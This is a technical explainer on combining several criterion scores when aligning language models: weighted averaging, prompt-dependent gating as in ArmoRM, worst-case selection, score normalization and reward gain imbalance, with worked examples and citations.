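# Gating, averaging and worst-case selection when aligning a language model to several criteria

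## Three ways to turn several scores into one decision

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then adjust it to produce responses that people prefer, a stage called preference training. This stage uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2025) describes the usual process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from instruction tuning through training a reward model to several ways of optimizing against it.

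Developers want responses that are helpful, harmless and accurate, but a response can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives this as an important reason why annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. In a small trial with 200 pairs of responses, Quan's annotators agreed more often when they scored each response on five separate qualities, such as readability and logic, before choosing an overall winner. Training still needs a single number or ranking, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. The basic options are averaging them with fixed weights, using a gate that sets the weights for each prompt, and judging each response by its lowest score.

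### How scores steer a model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune the model on good examples, collect comparisons between its responses, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in detail. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

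A judge does similar work without special training. It is a general language model instructed to score a response, or compare two, on a stated criterion. Quan used the commercial model Ernie Bot to label pairs of responses on one quality at a time. Language models tend to favour one position in a pair, so Quan submitted every pair twice, once in each order, and kept only those where the verdicts agreed.

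Researchers call the language model in training a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that maximizes their scores without limit can end up with responses that score well and serve people badly. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximizes

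$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution lies from the old one, and β sets the price of that distance.

Two other methods avoid reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives its drift from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest n in its experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) identifies a mapping between policies and reward functions that lets a simple cross-entropy loss replace both the separate reward model and the reinforcement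 learning. The drift penalty remains because the loss includes the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

With several criteria, a combined score replaces r in each of these methods. Best-of-n uses it only to pick the top response, and DPO uses it only to label one response in each pair as chosen. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score.

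### One weighted sum

Let r_k(x, y) be the score of response y on criterion k, with all K criteria on a common scale from 0 to 1. Each of the three rules computes

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

and they differ only in what the weights may depend on. Under averaging the weights are constants, the same for a medical question as for a request for a poem. A gate replaces them with functions of the prompt, w_k(x), so the medical question can put more weight on accuracy.

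The minimum does not look like a weighted sum at all, but it is one. Call the lowest of the K scores m. Every score is at least m, so any weighted sum of them is at least m too, since the weights add up to one. And the sum comes down to exactly m when all the weight sits on the lowest criterion. Hence

$$\min_k r_k(x,y) = \min_{w} \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Worst-case selection is therefore a weighted sum under the least favourable weights, which put all the weight on the response's lowest-scoring criterion. These weights depend on the response as well as the prompt.

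A gated score can never be lower than the minimum for the same response, because the gate's weights are fixed before the response exists and the opponent could choose those same weights. The difference between the two scores is the sum of w_k(x) · (r_k − m), the weight on each stronger criterion times its lead over the weakest. The same argument applies to fixed averages. This does not show which rule is better, since a higher score for the same text does not make the text better.

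The identity also holds for whole policies. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) starts with the problem of maximizing the lowest average score and rewrites it as a weighted-sum objective that an outer step minimizes over the weights. *MPO* averages the scores over prompts and responses first, so the opponent must choose one set of weights for the whole policy rather than one for each response. This makes it weaker than the opponent in the formula above.

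### Three responses, three winners

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the model produces three candidate responses. Response A explains a strong method in full but leaves out the warning against mixing certain products. B explains a milder method and includes every warning. C is rather vague about both the method and the risks. The table gives their scores and the combined score under each rule, with the winner in bold.

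| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal average | Gate (0.9, 0.1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | **0.895** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.75** | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.655 | 0.651 | **0.65** |

Equal averaging selects B, whose high harmlessness makes up for its modest helpfulness. A gate trained mostly on innocuous household questions might well return weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. A would then win easily, with a gated score that exceeds its minimum by 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The minimum ranks A last. It ranks C above B because helpfulness is the lower score for both and C leads there by 0.05, so B's much larger lead on harmlessness has no effect. The choice of rule would also affect training, since in a DPO pair made of B and C, the chosen response would be B under equal averaging and C under the minimum.

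No fixed weighting can select C over both A and B. If h is the weight on helpfulness, the weighted scores are 0.40 + 0.55h for A, 0.90 − 0.30h for B and 0.66 − 0.01h for C. A and B tie at about 0.72 when h ≈ 0.59, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than that, while C never scores above 0.66. A gate can't select C either, however well trained, because for a single prompt it amounts to a fixed weighting.

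Yet neither A nor B beats C on both criteria, so C is Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving on one criterion requires giving something up on the other. A Pareto-optimal option is called "supported" if it maximizes some weighted sum. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes, training on a sum with positive weights yields supported solutions. C is unsupported, and the minimum can select it only because the weights it gives the criteria change with the response. C may still not be worth choosing, since it scores 0.24 lower than B on harmlessness and only 0.05 higher on helpfulness.

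### Where linear weighting came from, and rewarded soups

Averaging came to language models from multi-objective reinforcement learning. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes that field's standard strategy as choosing weights, training a policy on the weighted sum of rewards, and repeating the training for every other set of weights that users might want. This can take many training runs, because small changes in preference can require a noticeably different policy. Summing is still common practice. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a change to GRPO, describes the ordinary multi-reward version as adding the rewards together first.

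Rame and colleagues averaged the models instead of the rewards. They trained one policy per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the policies' parameters with weights λ. Two training runs give a whole range of compromises between two rewards, and the user can pick λ afterwards by testing a few values. They tried this on LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta, with two summarization tasks and two reward models for each. Merging did about as well as repeated training on weighted rewards, with a fraction of the compute. Measured by shortfall from an ideal point, where lower is better, the merged models scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

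Averaging parameters works only if the merged network behaves like a compromise between the original networks, which is not guaranteed. *Bone Soups* (2025) gives a two-parameter counterexample in which merging two single-reward optima equally produces (2, 0), but the best point for the equally weighted reward is (2, −0.6). According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), a merged policy can do poorly on every objective when the original policies differ greatly.

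Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the policies' output probabilities instead. The policy that maximizes reward r_k under the drift penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). Because the λ_k sum to one, raising each such policy to the power λ_k and multiplying the results gives a product proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ λ_k r_k/β). This is exactly the policy that training on the weighted reward would aim for. However, the method requires keeping and running every policy at generation time. With a preset λ, both soups and products apply the same weights to every prompt, so both are forms of averaging.

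*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains one policy per reward and adds a single "negative" policy that captures the failures of all of them. In its own experiments on scientific reasoning, tool use and balancing helpfulness and safety, it reports better results than methods that combine the rewards.

### What "mixture of rewards" can mean

"Mixture of rewards" and the related "mixture of experts" have no fixed meaning in the literature, and two papers with nearly the same name may describe quite different systems. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses "mixture of experts" for a gate in the sense above. Its reward model, ArmoRM, scores many criteria and weights them by the prompt. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (Namgoong, Jung and colleagues, 2024)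 compares several designs, including one with an external router that sends each prompt to one of several complete reward models. In the formula, the chosen model has a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* also uses "routing" in this sense.

The design that Namgoong and colleagues call "Mixture of Reward Experts" differs from both of these. It is a single reward model containing small expert networks, and an internal router activates two of them at a time. *UMM-RM* (2025) also places its experts inside one reward model. Such experts pass on internal vectors, not scores for helpfulness or harmlessness, so there are no r_k to weight, and the router's choices don't directly show which criterion counts. In Quan's design, an outer router sorts the input into one of five tasks. Within each task, several experts, each trained on one quality, feed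 a small neural network that produces the reward. Because that network is non-linear, its output may fall below the lowest of the experts' scores.

Gates can also differ in what they take as input. In *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for sequences of states and actions, the gate computes the experts' weights from the whole sequence being evaluated. This corresponds to weights w(x, y) instead of w(x), so the argument that no gate can select C would not apply to it.

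In other papers, each score represents a group of people. Chakraborty and colleagues fit one reward function to each hidden group of annotators and then maximize the lowest reward. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also fits a reward function per group, but it averages the groups' preference probabilities rather than their rewards, using weights that depend on the prompt. The two kinds of average can favor different responses. Suppose a group with weight 0.4 scores response y₁ ahead of y₂ by 4 points, and a group with weight 0.6 scores it behind by 2. The average lead is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, so y₁ wins on averaged rewards. The groups' probabilities of preferring y₁ are 0.98 and 0.12, and their weighted average is 0.46, which is below 0.5, so y₂ wins on averaged probabilities.

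Surveys do not always distinguish these methods. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) discusses Quan's model, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned copies and the work of Rame's group together under the heading of mixture-of-experts. A reader can tell what a given "mixture" does by checking what its weights multiply and what they depend on.

### Two kinds of minimum

"Worst case" is just as ambiguous, and the confusion does more harm here because evidence for one kind of minimum is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. In the drain example, the minimum is taken over different criteria. Response A is both very helpful and risky, so its scores of 0.95 and 0.40 are both correct. Using the minimum reflects a decision that strength on one criterion should not make up for weakness on another.

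Coste and colleagues take the minimum over five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, so all five estimate the same quantity rather than separate criteria. Where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Optimization favors responses that a reward model scores too highly, and averaging the five scores protects only partly against this, because one large overestimate can still raise the mean. The minimum is too high only if all five models overestimate, which can still happen, particularly when they share training data.

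Their experiments support this. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, and measured performance with a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. With best-of-n, performance on that measure eventually declined when responses were selected by the mean score, but not when they were selected by the minimum. With reinforcement learning, using the minimum reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small drift penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the approach to DPO, using the lowest of several implicit rewards, each an estimate of the same true reward.

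If measurement were perfect, the five reward models would agree on every response and their minimum would equal their mean, but the minimum over helpfulness and harmlessness would still put A last. The results of Coste and colleagues therefore support caution about measurement error, but they are not evidence that a policy should be selected by its weakest criterion. The minimum over user groups in *MaxMin-RLHF* is like the minimum over criteria, because groups can want different things without anyone being mistaken.

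Textbooks can blur the line between combining several estimates of one criterion and combining scores on different criteria. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the combination of reward models as a way to get a more reliable estimate, then suggests building the component models either from different subsets of the data or around different aspects of alignment. Only the first option gives several estimates of the same criterion. A system can do both, and can use a different rule for each. With several reward models per criterion, one could take the lowest estimate of helpfulness and the lowest estimate of harmlessness to guard against error, then average the two so that a strong score on one criterion may still make up for a weak score on the other.

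## Making the scores of different criteria comparable

In the drain example, both criteria ran from 0 to 1, and we assumed that 0.65 for helpfulness is as good as 0.65 for harmlessness. Raw scores are rarely so easy to compare. A reward model can return any real number, a judge may use a scale of 1 to 5, and an automatic format check returns 0 or 1. Before combining the scores, we have to choose a zero point and a unit for each criterion, and the choice affects each rule differently.

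### Shifting and stretching the scores

Suppose a stricter judge takes 0.2 off every harmlessness score, which leaves A with 0.20, B with 0.70 and C with 0.46. With fixed weights, every response's average falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Selecting the response with the highest minimum score now picks B instead of C, because C's lowest score is now 0.46 for harmlessness, while B's is still 0.60 for helpfulness.

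Multiplying every helpfulness score by 3 changes the equal average too, to 1.625 for A, 1.35 for B and 1.305 for C, so the average selects A. This has the same effect as putting 0.75 of the weight on the original helpfulness score, well above the 0.59 at which A overtakes B. The minimum again selects B. Harmlessness is now the lower score for all three responses, so helpfulness no longer affects the minimum.

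| Change to the scores | Equal average | Gate (0.9, 0.1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | C |
| Harmlessness minus 0.2 | B | A | B |
| Helpfulness times 3 | A | A | B |
| The same shift or positive multiple for both | B | A | C |

A gate trained after one criterion's scores are stretched can partly correct for the change. If the helpfulness scores are tripled, weights of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness restore the ranking that an equal average of the original scores gave. These weights also make every combined score 1.5 times as large, which weakens the drift penalty in reinforcement learning unless the developer raises β to match. A gate trained before the change keeps its old weights. A gate that reads only the prompt cannot correct an error that differs between two responses to that prompt.

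Welfare economics has long faced a version of this problem, with people in place of criteria. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which applies welfare economics to cutbacks in electricity generation, explains that the admissible rules depend on which comparisons between people are meaningful. If neither levels nor gains of utility are comparable, no continuous rule meets the standard axioms. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that a planner who follows Arrow's axioms and can compare gains, but not levels, must add the utilities up. By analogy, a weighted sum requires the developer to say how much harmlessness one point of helpfulness is worth. Using the minimum instead requires the developer to say whether a given level of helpfulness is worse than a given level of harmlessness.

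### Reward models have no natural zero

Preference data doesn't determine where zero lies on a reward model's scale. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert notes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt, which makes the minimum or median of several such reward models "meaningless". They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxic or not toxic, need no adjustment.

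Eisenstein's group combined several estimates of one quality. When the criteria differ, the remedy only partly makes their scores comparable, because it puts zero near the middle of whatever responses the annotators compared. Middling answers to requests for a poison recipe and a soup recipe could both get a harmlessness score near zero, even though the first may be dangerous and the second is almost certainly safe.

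In *MPO*, Wang and colleagues replace each reward with

$$r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\left[\exp\left(r_k(x,y')/\beta\right)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so any constant specific to that prompt cancels. They consider normalization particularly important for the minimum, because a reward that is lower than all the others for every response would otherwise largely determine the policy. But this formula only shifts the scores, so a reward with ten times the spread of another still has ten times the spread afterwards.

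### Spread acts as a hidden weight

Adding a constant to one criterion's scores doesn't change how averaging ranks the responses, but a criterion whose scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. GRPO trains on each response's advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's mean, measured in standard deviations. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where developers add several rewards together before this step. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

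Ichihara's group saw this effect when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the model paraphrased the sentence in English instead of translating it. A separate judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent when the rewards were normalized separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between a voting reward and a reward for the model's own certainty. When the rewards were summed before normalization, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

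*Swiss-Knife* (2026), which combines criteria while a model generates text, reports median score spreads of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. It predicts that equal weights would give these criteria about 52, 39 and 9 per cent of the influence. As predicted, removing normalization hurt honesty most and did not significantly change safety. However, it also left another term in the selection score hundreds of times larger than the criterion scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unequal spreads.

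Even when rewards share a scale, it matters whether they are normalized before or after they are added. *GDPO* gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, normalizing them gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so passing both tests earns no more than passing one. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. *GDPO* also warns that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the stated weights, a problem that rescaling cannot fix.

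### What each normalization assumes

A z-score subtracts a criterion's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Ichihara's group proves that adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the resulting ranking. But using z-scores means assuming that one standard deviation matters equally on every criterion. If all the responses to a question about soup score between 0.97 and 0.99 for harmlessness, z-scores make those trivial differences count as much as real differences in helpfulness. Taking the minimum z-score also picks out the criterion on which a response is furthest behind its competitors, even though its score on that criterion may be perfectly acceptable.

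Methods differ in which scores they use to calculate the mean and standard deviation. *DARC* (2026) calculates them separately for each prompt, which requires scoring all the candidates before ranking any. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates them from the current batch, then applies a gate and a veto. When these statistics change during training, the same raw score can earn different rewards at different steps. To avoid this, *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) calculates them once, from the starting policy's responses to a validation set, and keeps them fixed, though they may describe the policy's later responses poorly.

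Range scaling maps the lowest score on each criterion to 0 and the highest to 1. It assumes that the difference between the lowest and highest scores matters equally on every criterion, and a single response can change those extremes. In the drain example, the scaled scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 1 for B, and 0.14 and 0.52 for C. A and B now tie on the equal average, and the minimum still selects C. Adding a useless fourth response, with raw scores of 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness, raises B's lowest scaled score to 0.53 and C's to 0.52. The minimum then selects B, although the raw scores of B and C are unchanged.

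If a criterion has the same score throughout the group, the formula divides zero by zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking sets of recommendations, adds a small constant to the denominator and raises very low results to a small positive value, so such a criterion doesn't rank any member of the group above another. Developers can also fix the range in advance if they know it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compared that approach with scoring each response against the rest of its batch and found similar trade-offs between criteria.

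Anchoring measures each score relative to a response whose quality people understand. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract the score of a reference response from each reward before applying a log-sigmoid function. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is not a useful reference for helpfulness, so they sample 64 responses to each prompt and use the 85th percentile of their helpfulness scores. A difference of zero then means "as good as the reference" on both criteria. Treating the harmlessness of a refusal as equivalent to the helpfulness of an 85th-percentile answer is still a value judgement, but people can inspect it.

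The equivalent for a judge is a written description of each score level, so that 3 out of 5 means "acceptable" on every criterion. This works only if the judge applies the descriptions equally strictly across criteria, and judges may not do that even when the question is much simpler.

### Reward gain imbalance

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, asked a judge whether a response satisfied each criterion in a list, yes or no. The score D is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so every criterion has the same nominal scale and the same zero. The reward gain of criterion k, written Δ_k, is the average score of the responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not.

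With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for each criterion, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Under equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10.

Each score equals a baseline a_k, plus the gain if the response satisfies the criterion, plus a residual ε. Suppose response i satisfies S_i of the K criteria and response j satisfies S_j. Their average scores then differ by exactly

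$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

where Δ̄ is the average gain. The baselines cancel because both responses share them.

In an example with three criteria, response i satisfies the first two and scores (4, 4, −10), while response j satisfies only the third and scores (−4, −4, 12). The gains are 8, 8 and 22. The base signal favours i by 4.22, but the imbalance term is −6.22 and the residual is zero, so j's average score is higher by 2. If the better response had satisfied the high-gain criterion, the imbalance would have widened its lead instead.

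Mistral's raw scores correctly ordered 99.00 per cent of the 598 PointRubric pairs with a positive imbalance term and 86.44 per cent of the 671 with a negative one. About 91 of the 97 errors were therefore among the negative pairs. Some gap is inevitable because a negative term narrows the margin by definition. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 98.08 and 94.25 per cent.

Subtracting each criterion's baseline and dividing by its gain made the results worse when Fan's group tried it, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of candidate groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. Correcting raw scores this way lowered accuracy with both judges on both datasets, by as much as 15 percentage points. Their explanation is that division also enlarges the residuals of low-gain criteria relative to the others.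 A typical residual of 1 on a criterion with a gain of 2 becomes 0.5, while a residual of 2 on a criterion with a gain of 20 becomes only 0.1, so the least reliable criterion adds the most noise.

The procedure may also have contributed to the drop. If all or none of the candidates in a group satisfied a criterion, its gain could not be estimated, so the criterion kept its raw score. Noise on that much larger raw scale could then outweigh the other criteria, whose gains were now 1. Binary scores stay between 0 and 1 with or without the correction, and their accuracy barely changed. The experiment is good evidence against this correction, but weaker evidence against equal gains in themselves.

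### Clipping, and a learned set of weights

Fan's group proposes dual-center clipping instead. For each prompt, the method pools the scores of all candidates on all criteria and sorts them. It tries every split into a low and a high cluster, and keeps the one that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. The two medians, c₋ and c₊, become limits. The method raises any score below c₋ to c₋ and lowers any score above c₊ to c₊, so two responses can differ by at most c₊ − c₋ on any criterion. It then averages each response's clipped scores. In the example above, the limits are −4 and 4. Response i becomes (4, 4, −4), j becomes (−4, −4, 4), and i wins.

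Clipped scores ranked more groups entirely correctly than raw scores did in all four combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.48 to 5.13 points. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. Of 1,964 group rankings, 1,007 were correct with clipping on both sides and 1,004 with clipping only from above. Training Mistral with GRPO on clipped scores also raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, averaged over three runs, compared with 45.8 for training on raw scores.

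The same paper tests a small neural network that sets the criterion weights for each prompt. Unlike most gates, it takes as input only the candidates' scores and a label marking each criterion as hard or soft, not the prompt's text. It returns one positive weight per criterion, shared by all candidates, so it could not select C in the drain example either.

Compared with equal weights, the learned weights improved exact-ranking accuracy in nine of ten settings and lowered it by 0.19 points in the other. The gains were often small. With Mistral's raw scores, the learned weights raised accuracy from 75.82 to 76.20 per cent, while clipping the scores raised it to 80.23 per cent with equal weights and 81.65 per cent with learned weights. The benchmark's official weights, 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones, lowered accuracy in four settings and made no difference in two, even though the correct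 ranking in this test was based on those weights.

These results do not apply to selection by the minimum score. Every method in the study averages, and the correct answer is always a count of satisfied criteria or a weighted count. A response that meets five criteria and fails badly on safety therefore ranks above one that meets four including safety. The baselines a_k also cancel in the analysis, but they can determine the minimum. Clipping would also be hard to use with the minimum, because all responses with at least one score at or below c₋ would tie.

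### Checking comparability on a held-out sample

A developer can test the scores before training by sampling several responses to each of a set of held-out prompts.

1. Ask people to label whether each response satisfies each criterion, without showing them the scores.
2. Measure the spread of each criterion's scores within a prompt and multiply it by the criterion's weight. If the results are far from the intended balance, the stated weights are misleading.
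3. Use the labels to calculate each criterion's gain and the typical size of its residuals. Where the residuals are large relative to the gain, improve the judge or clip the scores before considering any rescaling.
4. For the minimum, compare how often people accept responses with the same score on different criteria. If they accept 90 per cent of responses that score 0.6 for harmlessness and half of those that score 0.6 for helpfulness, the levels are not comparable.
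5. Shift and stretch each criterion by amounts that seem plausible, and count how many prompts get a different winner under the chosen rule.
6. Repeat the check on responses from a partly trained policy, since its scores may have a different mean and spread.

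## Weighting the criteria separately for each prompt

Any fixed weight on harmlessness will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Harmlessness matters little when a user asks for help with algebra, but much more when they ask about mixing cleaning products. ArmoRM, a gated reward model that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, scores each response on 19 criteria and uses a small network to set the weights based on the prompt. Its code is public.

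### Nineteen scores from one model

ArmoRM is based on a Bradley–Terry reward model that several members of the same team had earlier helped to train from Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. After reading a prompt and a response, the model holds a long list of numbers at the last token, called the hidden state, which encodes the text so far. Wang and colleagues added a linear layer W that turns this hidden state f(x, y) into 19 scores. Each output of the layer is called a head. They fitted the heads by least squares to a vector of ratings r:

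$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top f(x,y) - r\|^2$$

Freezing the rest of the model made it possible to compute the hidden states once, save them and fit the heads on a CPU.

The labels are absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for honesty. Dataset creators often convert such ratings into pairwise preferences, which loses information because responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as responses rated 2 and 3. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, including one from 0 to 4, one from 1 to 10 and one that only marks responses as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues mapped them all linearly to the range 0 to 1. No response had ratings on all 19 criteria, so the loss skips the missing ones.

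Some criteria appear twice under similar names. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings come from 200 people in the United States, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4 following different instructions, so Wang and colleagues gave each its own head. The choice of heads affects the balance between criteria before anyone trains a gate. Five of the 19 heads concern computer code and only one concerns safety, so equal weights would give safety about 5 per cent of the total.

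### Correcting for verbosity

Most of the heads turned out to be strongly correlated with the one for verbosity, which predicts how wordy a person would rate the response. A gate with non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that most of its inputs share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

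They choose each λ_k so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long response with scores of 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.35, while a short one with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 drops to 0.55 and now scores higher. The correction removes the correlation across the whole dataset, so length may still raise or lower scores on a particular kind of prompt.

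In a 2024 post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues ran the finished model on a request for synonyms of "beautiful" and printed the three largest coefficients on the raw scores. The coefficient for verbosity was −0.109. With a negative coefficient, the combined score is no longer an average of the raw scores and can fall below the lowest of them. The guarantee that a gated score never falls below the minimum therefore applies only to the corrected scores.

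The largest coefficient, 0.199, belonged to code complexity, even though the question was about synonyms. That head learned only from programming examples, so its output on other text may reflect something other than code complexity. Readable weights are useful only if each head measures what its name suggests, and researchers have since audited ArmoRM's heads.

### A gate that reads only the prompt

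The gate takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Llama reads from left to right, so this state doesn't depend on the response, and the model computes it anyway on the way to scoring the response. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units turns it into 19 numbers called logits, z_k. A softmax then converts the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

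To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze the language model and the heads and used about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. With R as the weighted sum of the corrected scores, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here β is a learned scale that starts at 100 and is unrelated to the drift penalty. The loss needs it because the scores span such a small range. Scaling by β = 100 raises the predicted preference for a lead of 0.05 from 51 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss is best copied from the published paper, because the version in the post omits β and has an error in the denominator that reduces the whole expression to the score of the rejected response.

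Training the gate took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card, so a developer who already has the heads needs little compute to retrain it on new preferences.

### How one preference pair changes the weights

Let d_k be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one on criterion k, which is negative if the rejected response scored higher. The combined lead is D = Σ w_k d_k. Raising logit z_k raises w_k and lowers all the other weights, and differentiating the softmax gives ∂D/∂z_k = w_k(d_k − D). The chain rule then gives

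$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)\; w_k\,(d_k - D)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a criterion gains weight relative to the others when its lead exceeds the combined lead.

Suppose the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.1 for the drain question, and an annotator prefers B to A. B trails by 0.35 on helpfulness and leads by 0.50 on harmlessness, so D = 0.9 × (−0.35) + 0.1 × 0.50 = −0.265, which wrongly ranks A above B. With β = 1, the factor σ(−βD) is 0.566. A step of size 1 raises the harmlessness logit by 0.566 × 0.1 × 0.765 = 0.043 and lowers the helpfulness logit by the same amount. The weights move in the right direction, to 0.892 for helpfulness and 0.108 for harmlessness, but the weighted score is still higher for A.

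If the step is repeated on the same pair, B overtakes A after 14 updates. With a starting weight of 0.01 on harmlessness, this takes about 110 updates because of the factor w_k. With two criteria, w_k(d_k − D) equals w₁w₂ times the difference between their leads, which is 0.0765 at a weight of 0.1 and only 0.0084 at 0.01. Wang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that reduces the delay by rescaling small gradients. But the gate's parameters serve all prompts, so the gradients from the few pairs that need more weight on harmlessness are still combined with larger gradients from many others.

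If the chosen response leads by 0.2 on both criteria, then d_k = D for each and the pair doesn't change the weights, however clear the annotator's preference. The gate learns only from pairs on which the leads differ, even if both leads have the same sign. With leads of 0.1 and 0.5, any weights would rank the pair correctly, but training still shifts weight to the second criterion. A criterion with widely spread scores can therefore gain weight as long as its scores tend to match the annotators' preferences.

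A criterion can also lose weight even if its scores never favour the wrong response. If all the responses to a household question are equally safe, the lead on harmlessness is zero, and d_k − D is negative for harmlessness whenever helpfulness correctly favours the chosen response. Each such pair slightly lowers the weight on harmlessness, so a gate trained mostly on innocuous questions could arrive at weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The weights reflect which scores helped to predict the annotators' choices in the training data, which may differ from how much a failure on each criterion would matter.

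### Fixed weights against the gate

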